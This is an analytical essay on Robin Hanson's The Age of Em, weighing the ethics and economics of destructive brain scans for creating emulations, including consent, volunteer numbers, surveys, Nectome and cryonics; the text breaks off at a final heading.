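# Robin Hanson's The Age of Em and the ethics of destructive brain scanning

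## The book's scenario and the scan that destroys the brain

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who trained in physics and worked for nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) forecasts a society of brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular people's brains, accurate enough to think and work as those people did. Oxford University Press published the hardback in June 2016 and a revised paperback, with 18% more text, in June 2018. The forecast covers subjects from wages and cooling pipes to law, romance and swearing. Making an em requires scanning a person's brain, and the first scanners good enough to do this would probably destroy the brain they record. The first ems would therefore probably require someone to agree to a destructive scan, or someone else to make that decision for them.

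### What an em is

"Em" is Hanson's short word for a brain emulation. He defines it on page 6 of the *Introduction* and opening chapters posted on the book's website. Engineers scan one particular person's brain, recording what its cells are like and how they connect, and then write a computer model whose parts pass signals to one another in the same way. If the model is accurate enough, it responds to what it sees and hears much as the original person would. One could talk with it, Hanson adds, and persuade it to do useful jobs. (Whether the original person lives on as the em is a separate matter, on which he also has views.)

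The definition starts from a particular brain because Hanson assumes that engineers will be able to copy a mind long before they understand one. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compares the task to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can write an emulator that lets the new machine run the program without knowing how the program works. On this assumption, nobody can rearrange an em beyond a limited set of tweaks or design a worker from scratch, so every em has to come from a person.

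Making an em requires three technologies: fast, cheap computers; brain scanners with enough spatial and chemical resolution; and models of how each kind of brain cell processes signals. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* also lists these as the book's requirements. Hanson told Scientific American that none of the three was good enough yet, but that all of them probably would be within about a century.

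The order in which computers, scanners and cell models become ready matters to the people scanned. If computers come last, Hanson expects a broad transition that people see coming. If scanners come last, he expects a narrow transition that people still see coming. If cell models come last, he expects it to be narrow and a surprise. Some scans or preserved brains might then already be in storage when it suddenly becomes possible to run them, and the people they came from would have agreed to something much vaguer than what happened.

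Hanson's economic scenario also depends on ems arriving before other kinds of artificial intelligence take the jobs. He assumes that such systems will be less than halfway to human abilities when ems appear. By 2026, AI built without brain scans had advanced much faster than he assumed, which makes the em economy less likely than it seemed in 2016. The question of consent remains, since a person might want to become an em even without the prospect of a job.

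### How a scan destroys the brain

A scanner has to record structures as small as a synapse, the contact through which one nerve cell signals to another. A synapse is usually well under a thousandth of a millimetre across. Hospital MRI machines can scan living people, but they blur many thousands of cells into each point of the image. Electron microscopes can resolve synapses, but their beams need a vacuum and barely penetrate tissue. The brain therefore has to be dead and hardened before it is imaged, one thin layer at a time.

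The process begins with fixation. Technicians pump a preservative, glutaraldehyde, through the blood vessels to bond the cells' proteins together in place. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who has campaigned for research on brain preservation, regards this as the best method known. His *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* (2018) argues for following it with cold storage, so that a later generation can scan and emulate the brain. Fixation ends the brain's life before scanning begins, and nobody knows how to reverse it.

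Next the technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals, so that membranes show up under the electron beam, and embed it in plastic. In the older technique, a diamond knife cuts extremely thin sections, which the microscope images one by one. Hayworth (2015) describes a newer and more reliable technique, serial block-face imaging. The microscope photographs the surface of the block, a blade shaves off a layer some tens of nanometres thick, and these steps repeat until the block is gone. Software then lines up the pictures and traces each cell and its synapses through the stack. To turn the resulting map into an em, engineers would still have to add the cell models and run the emulation.

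A destructive scan records the brain's structure by a process the living brain does not survive. Gentler methods may come later.

One sceptic objected that nobody could slice a brain without ruining countless synapses, however thin the slices. Hayworth replied that electron microscopists had been embedding, slicing and imaging brain tissue since 1958, and building three-dimensional models of every synapse in it. His reply answers the objection for small pieces of tissue, which is all he claimed, but it does not show that the same can be done with a whole human brain.

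Progress since then has been steady, but there is still a long way to go. Researchers published the wiring of a roundworm, which has 302 nerve cells, in 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which holds around half a billion synapses. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. Preservation is further along than scanning. By 2018 a company had fixed and cold-stored whole rabbit and pig brains with their fine structure apparently intact. A wiring map is also not an em, and researchers had the worm's map for decades without being able to run a model that behaved like the worm.

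In Cryonics magazine's *The Age of EM* (2017), the economist James Miller imagines engineers who must slice a brain thinly to scan it, "so the procedure can't be done on the living", and who therefore look for volunteers who will soon die. Engineers could in fact scan a living person this way, but the procedure would kill the person. Someone who wanted the best possible scan would have a reason not to wait for death, because brain tissue starts to deteriorate soon after the blood stops. For the same reason, laboratories usually perfuse their animals under deep anaesthesia while the heart still beats. A person scanned while alive would have to agree to be killed, whereas agreeing to a scan after legal death resembles donating one's body to science.

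### What the original would be agreeing to

Ems are valuable because they are cheap to copy. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of a company with a thousand openings for programmers. It finds one very smart and very hard-working person and copies her a thousand times. With labour in unlimited supply, pay falls towards the cost of an em's hardware. Hanson estimates that nearly all wages will be within a factor of four of that cost once about 1,000 people have been scanned and engineers have about 1,000 useful tweaks. This is a subsistence wage, but an em earning it need not go hungry or fall ill, and lives in a comfortable virtual reality.

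All the copies descended from one original make up a "clan". Competition favours the originals best suited to em work, so a few clans fill most of the jobs. Hanson puts their number at about a thousand on page 9 of the opening chapters, but he told Cerullo in *An Interview of Robin Hanson On His New Book* that most ems would come from the few hundred biggest clans. Either way, the em economy needs very few originals, and they are people at the level of Olympic medallists or heads of state.

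Much of the work is done by "spurs", copies that split off for a task of several hours and then end or retire to a far slower speed. Hanson writes that most ems at any one time are spurs. So if an original signs up and the clan succeeds, the choice leads to an enormous number of working lives, most of them over within a day, rather than a single second life. It also commits beings who do not exist yet, although Hanson expects them to be glad of it because most ems would remember having agreed beforehand to the purpose they were made for.

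People who refuse the scan do not starve in Hanson's scenario, at least if they own something. Most humans can no longer earn wages, but they live far from the em cities in comfortable retirement on their investments (page 8 of the opening chapters). Hanson explains in Cryonics magazine that humans as a group start out owning most of the capital, and that their capital doubles as fast as the economy, perhaps every month. This is much less reassuring for a person whose only asset is a job. Hanson advises readers to diversify away from wages before the em era begins. Someone who hadn't might see a scan as the only way left to earn a living, which would affect how free the choice was.

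### What Hanson has written about destructive scans

Hanson's plainest statement that scanning destroys the brain is in the summary of the labour chapter on the book's website: "The first scans are destructive, and of peak-career humans." Later scans, he writes, are of young people, who are better able to learn. He hedges neither claim, but he leaves open whether the later scans destroy the brain too. This matters because a twenty-year-old has more to lose than a fifty-year-old. The book's definition on page 6 and its summary of conclusions on pages 8 to 12 do not mention what happens to the scanned brain.

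To work out wages, Hanson assumes in the book "that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new job openings", a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in his release-day review for Econlib. The assumption concerns ems who already exist and lose nothing when a copy starts up, though it could be misread as being about flesh-and-blood people deciding whether to give up their brains. Hanson had already argued in his 1994 paper *If Uploads Come First* that a few such human volunteers would be enough.

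According to Nicole Weinstock's paraphrase in a Cryonics magazine profile, Hanson thinks a likely source for the first ems is consenting cryonics patients, people who arranged for an organisation to preserve them at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of revival. She also paraphrases him as saying that early scanning "may" damage the physical brain, a softer word than the one on the website. Hanson has a personal interest in the subject, having been a member of Alcor, the cryonics organisation that publishes the magazine, since 1995. He advises fellow members, "When emulation becomes possible, grab it," rather than take the additional risk of waiting for a full-body revival.

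Of the two kinds of volunteer, the cryonics patient gives up much less than the peak-career human. The patient is already legally dead and loses only the chance of some other kind of revival. Hanson puts peak productivity today at around 40 to 50, so the peak-career human is probably healthy and would lose decades of life. Both accounts could be true if, for instance, the patients supply the first trial ems and star professionals follow once employers want them. But even if scanning the patients is harmless, that is not a reason to accept scanning the professionals.

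### A forecast that people will volunteer

Hanson writes on page 7 of the opening chapters, "I mainly try to foresee what will be, rather than what should be," though he hopes that policy insight will follow. He is more exact in a passage that Caplan quotes in Econlib, where he first seeks what is likely "if no special effort is made to avoid it" and then turns to what he might prefer or want to warn against. His baseline also has competitive markets with little regulation.

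Hanson's forecast assumes that nobody makes a special effort to change the outcome, and a law against scanning living people would be such an effort. Because the forecast describes what happens if nobody prevents the scans, it can't serve as a reason not to prevent them. Hanson's stated method doesn't require that inference, but readers can easily make it, because a future full of contented ems makes the question of whether to allow the first scans seem settled.

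Suppose the forecast is right, and a few hundred brilliant people in their forties sign the forms. Their signatures only partly settle whether a company may pump fixative into their arteries. English law treated killing a man in a duel as murder even though both men had agreed to fight. To conclude that the volunteers may be scanned, one must also show that they understand what they are agreeing to, that they are not driven to it, that a person can release others from the duty not to kill, and that nobody else has a strong enough complaint. Each of these may be true, but a forecast of who will volunteer doesn't establish any of them.

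The forecast still matters to lawmakers. Hanson expects the first cities that support ems to gain an advantage, so a country that banned destructive scans might lose the business to other countries. That is a reason to think a ban would be costly or would push the scans abroad, but it has no bearing on whether the scans are acceptable.

Hanson told Cerullo that the em world seemed to him an improvement over ours but "far from a utopia". Whether that world is good is a separate question from whether the first scans were ethical. Slate Star Codex quotes Hanson's estimate that his analysis will usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without that condition. A volunteer who agreed to a destructive scan because of the life the book describes would therefore be giving up their brain for a future that Hanson himself considers uncertain.

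## The economic argument that a few volunteers would be enough

Hanson expects enough people to volunteer because he thinks an em economy needs very few. He set out the reasoning in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), using "upload" for what he later called an em. The article appeared 22 years before the book in *Extropy*, a magazine whose readers welcomed radical technology. He argues that selection will fill the em world with the few people who are willing to become ems and good at it, whatever most people prefer. The book's labour chapter covers the same ground, moving from supply and demand to the first ems, selection, and whether enough people would become ems.

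### How one willing person becomes a workforce

The argument starts with a shortage of labor. In Hanson's scenario, most of the world's wealth still consists of people's ability to work when ems arrive, because no other machine can replace it. Ems can replace it, and factories can make ems as fast as they can build the computers to run them.

Someone has to agree to the first scan. Early ems would have crude eyes and fingers, but Hanson thinks these would be good enough to write novels or do mathematics, and that such ems might find their lives worth living. He concludes that some people should be willing to be scanned, "even if their old brains were destroyed in the process". He cites no survey or count of willing people, but his argument doesn't need many. Investors can profit by funding a scan and taking a share of the em's wages. Hanson expects many ems as soon as these investments start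 making money.

He then imagines a contract lawyer who has already become an em. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care about having company, so she asks only whether the copy would find life worth living on its likely earnings, after repaying the loan for its hardware. She keeps agreeing to new copies as long as that income stays above some minimum, and each copy lowers lawyers' pay a little. Even if most other em lawyers refuse to copy themselves, pay falls towards the lowest income that any one of them will accept, and copies of that one person then make up a large share of all contract lawyers. Copies can borrow money to train for trades that no em knows yet. Hanson thinks ems would displace other workers even if scans were very expensive or volunteers very rare, but more slowly.

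One volunteer would not be quite enough, because a single em with no rivals could keep wages up by limiting the number of copies, and a small group could agree to do the same. Hanson says in a footnote that there must be too many willing ems for them to conspire. He also assumes in the book, in a passage that Econlib quotes, that the ems "have not organized to avoid competing with each other".

### The kind of person competition favours

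Hanson concedes that few people who would make productive ems would work for subsistence pay today. He doesn't expect the others to change their minds, but he expects them to stay rare as the willing few are copied many times. Investors would speed this up by seeking out "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", since they are the most likely to repay a loan.

Competition also affects attitudes to death. Suppose a new copy has a small chance of a large payoff, and will otherwise run out of money and lose its hardware. Someone who regards that ending as death will turn the venture down, while someone who thinks of it as forgetting a drunken party will accept, and over many such ventures the second person's copies will outnumber the first's. Hanson made much the same comparison to Cerullo in 2016, and added that the em world is competitive enough to select for attitudes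 that make ems productive. He doesn't expect recklessness to win, though. People who copied themselves just because they liked having copies would multiply for a while and then lose out.

The people most likely to accept a scan may therefore also be the ones the em economy rewards, so Hanson's forecast can hold even though most people would refuse. But people with pliable values may also be easy to persuade, which would make their signed consent weaker evidence that they wanted what they agreed to.

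### How few volunteers would do

Hanson's two figures for the number of dominant clans, about a thousand in one case and a few hundred in the other, count only the clans that succeed. Reason's review treats them as the number of brains uploaded, but Hanson told Cerullo that each human can start a clan, so engineers might scan far more people than succeed. The people whose clans failed would also have given up their brains. Hanson writes on the book's website that the top thousand clans know each other very well and discriminate against less common ones, so the ems of these people would face discrimination in the labour market too.

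An invented example shows how the numbers work. Suppose that one in a million of the world's 5 billion adults would accept a destructive scan. That makes 5,000 people. Suppose a tenth of them, 500, have the skills and temperament that employers want. If the economy runs 10 billion ems, each of the 500 has 20 million copies, and a scan costing $100 million adds $5 to the cost of each copy. Only the share of willing adults changes between the rows of this table:

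| Adults willing | Willing people | Suitable volunteers | Copies of each | Scan cost per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 2 million | $50 |
| 1 in 1 million | 5,000 | 500 | 20 million | $5 |
| 1 in 100 million | 50 | 5 | 2 billion | $0.05 |

When there are fewer volunteers, each scan serves more copies, so the cost of scanning per copy falls. Rare volunteers can also ask for more money, but with 500 of them, investors could pay each volunteer's family a billion dollars by spending another $50 per copy. If there were only five, they could easily agree to keep wages high, and Hanson's condition about conspiracies would not be met.

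The most doubtful assumption is that a tenth of the most accomplished people alive would volunteer, since they have unusually good lives to give up. If one adult in a million reaches the Olympic-medallist level that Hanson expects of ems, there are 5,000 such people. A tenth of them would be 500 volunteers, but if they are no more willing than anyone else, the expected number is 0.005. So a few volunteers may be enough to start an em economy, but its ems would be copies of the best people who volunteered, not of the thousand people in the world best suited to the work. The very best might follow later, if gentler scans arrived or if successful ems made the idea seem normal.

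### The first people scanned

According to Hanson, the first humans to be scanned gain an advantage. As he argued in 1994, early ems would have more experience and lower costs, and employers would already know what they could do. If a scan costs a lot compared with a copy, or if computers are cheap enough to run even the earliest ems very fast, then "billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost all the jobs.

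Ambitious people would therefore have a reason to be scanned early, when a scan is most likely to fail. Hanson expects that most brain models that fall slightly short would go crazy or attempt suicide, for instance because they misrepresent the hormones that regulate emotion. Engineers could do some of their testing on animals, but they would eventually need to try the method on a human brain.

In a footnote to the 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, if it were easier to get legal permission "to dissect and experiment with their brains". In another, he advises such patients to consider granting "explicit permission to become uploads". The advice is sensible, because nobody can ask patients for consent once they are frozen. But a patient who hoped to wake up healthy might not have agreed to become a faulty model that engineers run for a week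 and switch off. A useful consent form would have to cover failed attempts as well as successful ones.

Hanson also advises living readers who want to be among the first. They should ask themselves, "How much do you value life when it is hard and alien?" and whether they learn new skills quickly and get along with people like themselves. On the book's website, he tells anyone hoping to start a big clan to be very productive when the em era begins, or else young and very promising. In Cryonics (2017), he suggests that patients think about what sort of character to foster. All of this advice concerns who would succeed and leaves out what a healthy person would lose by trying.

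### Bans and delay

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson expects voters to react badly to competition from "machine-people" with strange values, and he thinks governments might forbid scanning or copying. He argues that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would eventually develop ems, so a ban would only delay them. Even a world government might miss secret scans. He would rather tax ems and give the proceeds to those who lose out.

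The small number of volunteers strengthens Hanson's point about bans. An em is software, so a few dozen scans in one permissive country could supply workers to the rest of the world. But a country could ban scanning healthy people without banning ems. If a few hundred brains are enough, it might get them from people who gave permission and then died of something else. However, most people die old, often with damaged brains, so their ems might compete poorly with those of people whom another country had scanned in their prime.

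Hanson also argues that delay would make the outcome more unequal. While politicians hold up scanning, computers keep getting cheaper. When ems arrive, the first few can then run faster and copy themselves at less cost, so they take more of the jobs before others can compete. He adds that a late transition would be more sudden, with a greater risk of war and unrest. In 1994 he concluded that people should, if anything, speed the technology up, and the book still recommends faster research on cell models.

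This depends on scans staying expensive while copies get cheaper. If neuroscientists kept improving scanners for their own purposes during the delay, more people could afford to be scanned at the start, and the first few might have less of a lead. A delay long enough for scanning to become survivable would help even more, since people could then take part without dying. Hanson's case against delay doesn't allow for either possibility.

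### Doubts about the volunteers

In a Financial Times review quoted in Hanson's *FT Reviews Age of Em*, Sarah O'Connor wrote that the forecast is plausible only if one believes that we will invent the technology and "be willing to scan and copy human brains". Hanson replied that if a hundred books on future scenarios are worth having, so are books on scenarios with a 1% chance of happening. That is a fair defence of writing the book, but it doesn't address willingness. His 1994 argument does, since it requires only a few people to be willing. O'Connor's doubt is still partly justified if "we" means society, because volunteers would need technicians, investors and a government that lets them go ahead, and widespread disgust could deprive them of all three.

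A reader reviewing the book on the site Hardcover writes that if the first scans destroy the originals, the people who accept "probably have some other unusual qualities", but doubts that these would matter much to the later society. Willingness might go with terminal illness, religious conviction or depression, for example, none of which makes someone better at a job such as contract law. If the first few dozen people scanned keep their early lead, billions of ems will inherit these traits. But the reviewer is right if younger people from later scans overtake them, as Hanson seems to expect.

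The longest dispute was with Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason. In June 2016, Caplan asked on Econlib why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. In a follow-up there the same year, he wrote that the whole forecast depends on which people get emulated, and that no simple standard academic theory covers this. *Robin's Turing Test*, published later on Bet On It, gives an economic reason for expecting docility. Caplan assumes that ems would be slaves, and argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on forcing them to comply.

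Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people can work much harder than we do and still be recognisably like us. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. He accepts that ems may be somewhat more submissive than today's workers, but thinks they are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he wrote that he and Caplan agree that competition would favour scanning the most productive people, but that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He had used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive, found no evidence in them that robot-like workers do better in modern jobs, and asked Caplan to cite some.

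Hanson has the better evidence on jobs that need initiative. But today's most productive people can choose their jobs and quit them, and many are highly paid. Nobody knows whether they would be as productive on subsistence pay, or whether a slightly less gifted but more obedient person would then be the better investment. Hanson's 1994 remark about pliable values suggests that investors would at least consider the more obedient person.

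Hanson also replies, in *Caplan Debate Status*, that because the first scans are destructive, the people scanned either regard ems as human and expect decent treatment, or die against their will. If scanning is voluntary, a company known for abusing its ems should struggle to recruit. The company therefore has a reason to promise good treatment, but much less reason to keep the promise after the scan, when the original can no longer withdraw. Hanson's two cases also leave out people who expect little for themselves but agree to be scanned in exchange for a payment to their families. If a few hundred volunteers are enough, a dishonest recruiter has to deceive only a few hundred people.

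### What AI does to the financial motive

Hanson wrote in 1994 that investors would make "big money" from uploads, but only "without A.I." In the same essay, he wrote that having loyal AI as capable as a person would be like owning a hundred skilled slaves, and there would be hardly any point in working. The Bayesian Investor blog's May 2016 review described this condition as one of the most uncertain, because it requires ems to live through many subjective centuries before anyone builds such an AI from scratch.

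By 2026 AI was doing a lot of skilled work, and it can be copied as easily as an em without destroying anyone's brain. Making more copies of an em doesn't protect an investor from this competition. In the example above, 20 million copies share the $100 million cost of a scan, but each copy still needs its own computer for as long as it works. If AI does the same job for less than the rent on that computer, every copy loses money. Ems would face this competition in the jobs where Hanson expected them to start. He thought janitors would be safe from uploads for longer than programmers, and programming is one of the skilled jobs in which AI has advanced furthest.

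Some demand for ems might remain in jobs where AI is weak or where customers want a particular person. That demand could pay for some scans, but probably not for an economy of billions of copies. People who want to become ems to go on living have a motive that doesn't depend on wages, and Hanson's advice to cryonics patients appeals mainly to this motive. They would have a harder time paying, though, because someone who wants a single em and has no employer to fund it must raise the whole $100 million rather than a $5 share.

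Cheap AI would also reduce one pressure to volunteer. People who had lost their jobs to AI could not get them back by becoming ems, so poverty would give them less reason to accept a scan for the wages. Most of the remaining volunteers would be people who wanted emulation for its own sake, or who preferred it to the death they already expected. Economic theory can't predict how many of them there would be.

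## What surveys and brain-preservation customers show about willingness

Hanson's argument needs only a few volunteers, but nobody can yet buy a destructive scan followed by emulation, so nobody has had to decide whether to have one. The closest evidence comes from surveys and from people who have paid a company, or signed up with one, to preserve their brains.

### What the public thinks of uploading

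In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues asked 1,007 native English speakers to read a short science-fiction story. A scientist injects himself with tiny robots, which replace his nerve cells one by one and copy his brain's functions onto a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. The participants then rated nine statements about his decision, such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct way," from 1 to 7. Average approval was 4.6 among people who thought the mind ends at death, 4.2 among those who weren't sure, and 3.9 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. All three averages were close to the neutral midpoint of 4, even though the upload works in the story.

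These participants were judging someone else's choice, and the researchers didn't ask whether they would take the scientist's place. A person can think it is fine to climb Everest without wanting to go. Early volunteers would also have no guarantee of waking up. The sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and about two-thirds of it was atheist or agnostic, so the general public might be less favourable. In any case, Hanson's argument depends on the most willing person in a million, and an average of 4 is compatible with thousands of eager volunteers or with none.

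The study is more useful on what kind of person approves. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things approved slightly less, with a correlation of −0.19 that accounts for about 4% of the variation. Earlier studies that Laakasuo and colleagues summarise found more approval among people who fear death, know a lot of science fiction, or score high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others. This is weak evidence, but if willingness follows the same pattern, people who find their work important would be slightly less likely than average to volunteer, and volunteers would be slightly more manipulative than average.

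### What neuroscientists and doctors expect

A sensible volunteer would want to know whether the scan was likely to work. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) asked 312 neuroscientists a version of this question. If a laboratory had perfectly preserved an animal's brain by fixation and cold storage, how likely was the brain to still hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? The median estimate was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Memory specialists had a lower median than the others (30% against 50%), though the difference could be due to chance.

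The median estimate was a 40% chance that someone could in theory build an emulation from such a brain accurate enough to reproduce the animal's memories, rising to 62% if researchers also had detailed recordings from that animal's own brain cells. This would give engineers a reason to prefer living volunteers, whose brain cells they could record first, to brains in storage. The median respondent expected the first human emulation around 2125, with a 10% chance by 2075. If that is right, most adults alive today could become ems only if someone preserved their brains first.

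Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the others replied to the survey invitation, and about a quarter of those who started didn't finish. Some described their answers as "wild speculation". One of the three researchers belongs to the European Biostasis Foundation, which stores cryonics patients. A real client's chances would be lower than these figures, because respondents were judging only what is possible in theory, assuming perfect preservation.

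Doctors are more pessimistic. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (McKenzie, 2026) surveyed 334 US physicians. Their median estimate of the chance that preservation under ideal conditions could keep enough information for revival was 25.5%. Even so, 49% were comfortable with patients choosing it, and 30% were uncomfortable. For patients who combine preservation with legal medical aid in dying, 44% supported starting the preservation before the heart stops, and 29% opposed it. These answers suggest that some doctors would help a dying patient get a destructive scan, though helping a healthy 45-year-old is a much bigger step.

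### Hanson's bet with Caplan

In 2017 Hanson offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that people surveyed about robot characters like those in *Westworld* would see them as creatures we should avoid hurting. The survey would repeat a ten-year-old study in which people rated how much various characters could feel and gave a robot a low rating. Hanson thought this was because the robot seemed to lack pain, pleasure, desire and personality, which ems would express more vividly than most humans. The bet concerned how people would treat ems, which would matter a great deal to a volunteer, rather than whether anyone would volunteer.

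Writing on Econlib, Caplan declined the bet. He gives little weight to any one academic paper, especially on a weird topic, and he found Hanson's reading of this one unconvincing. He also argued that even if survey respondents said ems were as human as they are, their answers wouldn't predict much about their behaviour, since most people who endorse vegetarianism don't practise it. A reader replied that Caplan's distrust of the study was a reason to accept the bet, because he should expect a better survey to go his way. But Caplan's point about vegetarians is a good one, and it applies equally to surveys about uploading.

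Caplan proposed bets on laws instead. He would bet that no country with more than 10 million people will give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States won't extend the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery, to AIs. A legal right to quit would protect a volunteer's ems better than sympathetic survey answers would.

### The people who paid Nectome

Paying for brain preservation takes more commitment than answering a survey, so the most interesting evidence of willingness seemed to arrive in March 2018. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”* described Nectome, a company that wanted to preserve brains until someone could upload them. *Nectome Wants to Preserve Your Brain for Decades* (Donnelly, 2018) reported that the company had 25 paying customers at $10,000 each. The founders planned to preserve terminally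 ill people who were still alive, so the procedure would kill them. Hanson's first volunteers would have to accept something similar, but they would include healthy people.

But the 25 had only paid refundable deposits to join a waiting list for a service that didn't yet exist, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation*. Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome* (2018) reported that the deposits totaled a little over $200,000. Nectome's co-founder later told Begley (*After ghoulish allegations, a brain-preservation company seeks redemption*, 2019) that there were just 30 "early supporters", and that nobody had been promised or even offered anything.

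One person on the list, Sam Altman, does resemble the people Hanson expects employers to want. He was 32, apparently healthy, and president of Y Combinator, the start-up programme that was backing Nectome. He told MIT Technology Review that he assumed his brain would be uploaded. However, he had signed up for a procedure to be done when he was dying, perhaps fifty years later, so he hadn't offered to give up those years. He could also ask for a refund.

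People can also withdraw as the procedure approaches. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) describes Valery Spiridonov, a programmer with a degenerative muscle disease who agreed to have a surgeon transplant his head onto a donor's body. He later pulled out and got married. Hanson's scenario needs only the people who go through with scanning, but no one can identify them from a waiting list.

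Scientists objected to Nectome almost immediately. MIT ended a research subcontract with the company within weeks. Fortune reported the Media Lab's explanation that neuroscientists didn't yet know whether any method could preserve all the molecules that memory depends on, or whether anyone could recreate a person's consciousness. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in *Time Traveling Refugees* that the company had no idea how to turn preserved brains back into people. Donnelly also quotes the neuroscientist Michael Hendricks, who called reanimation "an abjectly false hope", but Hendricks was writing in 2015 about the frozen tissue that cryonics companies store, so his criticism applies less directly to Nectome. MIT's first doubt has held up best, since neuroscientists were still split seven years later over whether a perfectly preserved brain would keep its memories.

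### What Nectome offers in 2026

Nectome has since changed its plan and now preserves people after legal death, its founder Aurelia Song explains in *Less Dead*, a March 2026 post. The company accepts only terminally ill people who arrange preservation in advance, travel to Oregon and use the state's medical aid-in-dying law. It keeps the whole body in cold storage and takes no position on whether revival should be biological or digital. Nectome's Borys Wróbel says in a New Scientist article, which Clark (2026) reposted as *Huge leap for brain preservation*, that clients would have to donate their brains and bodies to scientific research. He adds that a doctor independent of the company would have to approve and prescribe the aid in dying.

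Compassion & Choices (2026), which campaigns for aid-in-dying laws, counts 13 states and the District of Columbia where they are in force. The laws cover only mentally capable adults with a terminal illness, so a healthy person who wants to become an em can't use them. Oregon dropped its residency requirement in 2023, according to The Hospitalist's *Traveling To Die*, so eligible people from other states and countries can travel there to use its law.

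Nectome's initial price is $250,000, with a discount for people who buy early. When Song answered readers' questions under *Less Dead*, the company had made some sales but had not yet preserved anyone. The number of sales doesn't show how many people are willing to be preserved themselves, because a buyer can transfer the preservation to somebody else. For example, someone may buy one because they want to preserve a parent who might fall ill.

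The science is also disputed. One reader of *Less Dead* pointed out that the company's new study used only five pigs, that preservation failed in the first two, and that the researchers published no quantitative data and had an obvious conflict of interest. João Pedro de Magalhães of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that the method fixes the brain's structure with toxic chemicals and that nobody expects the tissue to be viable afterwards. This would matter less to someone who wanted to become an em, since the scan would destroy the tissue anyway. His doubt that a copy of him would be him is a more serious objection for such a person.

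### Cryonics members

Cryonics has a longer record. Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, the two largest organisations, have a few thousand living members between them, and each has preserved roughly 250 people in about fifty years. Membership can be a small commitment. Sparks Brain Preservation, a non-profit in the same field, charges no sign-up or annual fee, according to its *Services* page, although its standard brain preservation costs $45,000 when it is carried out.

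A few thousand willing people would be about enough for Hanson's scenario. But cryonics members have agreed only to preservation after legal death, and Hanson, himself a member, has shown no sign of wanting to be preserved before then. A few thousand could also be too low an estimate of how many people would be willing. People who consider cryonics a waste of money might feel differently about scanning after a long talk with an em scanned from a colleague.

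There is some evidence that a small number of people would accept a scan when they were dying or dead, but almost none about healthy people at the height of their careers. Finding out whether they would accept would require asking them directly, preferably with an offer they couldn't back out of once they had accepted.

### Does consent to preservation cover emulation?

If cryonics patients are among the first ems, as Hanson suggests, they will at least have agreed in writing to be preserved. But agreeing to preservation is a separate decision from agreeing to what is done with the preserved brain later.

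By 2019 Nectome had recruited the philosopher Anders Sandberg to set up an ethics board on informed consent and government access to preserved memories, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Controversial brain preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance*. Song writes in *Less Dead* that the company will ask clients whether to restrict destructive uploading. Clients might forbid it, allow it only after 100 years if there is no alternative, or allow it once 1,000 other people have done it and liked it. The company will also ask whether they want to be cremated if it is about to lose custody of their bodies.

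The option of waiting for 1,000 others is prudent, but if everyone chose it, nobody would go first. Engineers would have to find a first brain among people who had set no such condition. Some would be enthusiasts, while others might never have thought about it. Others might have had no say, since Sparks Brain Preservation also provides forms for relatives who want to preserve a loved one.

Even a client who ticks "yes" to uploading has agreed to much less than the life of an em. The two questions that Song calls most important don't cover how many copies a company may make, whether the copies must work to pay for their hardware, or whether the company may end a copy after an afternoon's task. Someone who pictured waking up once, among family, could reasonably say they never agreed to be copied 20 million times to work as contract lawyers. The donation to scientific research adds to the problem,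 because a laboratory could argue that running the emulation is research.

Courts have dealt with a smaller version of this problem. John Moore's doctors removed his spleen in 1976 to treat his leukaemia and then developed a valuable line of cells from it without telling him. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California ruled that Moore could sue his doctor for failing to disclose this interest, but that he had no property claim to the cells. Moore was alive to sue, whereas a preserved person depends on whoever has custody of the body, and custodians can fail. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* describes how an early cryonics organisation ran out of money when families stopped paying, and all but one of its clients thawed.

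One answer is for engineers to run a single copy of the em in comfortable surroundings, explain the situation, and make more copies only if it agrees. That would be far better than relying on an old consent form, but they would have to run the em before asking, and the first few might be too badly damaged to answer. The people asking would also control the em's computer, so if it refused, they could restart the same scan with no memory of the conversation and rephrase the question, repeating this until a copy said yes. A consent form for emulation would therefore need to limit how many times anyone may ask.

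## Whether the volunteer dies, and how losses are weighed against gains

What a healthy volunteer loses depends on whether the em is the same person. If it is, a destructive scan is a drastic move to new hardware. If it isn't, the scan kills the volunteer and creates someone else with the same memories. Hanson thinks there is no fact about whether the em is the same person.

### The forgotten party

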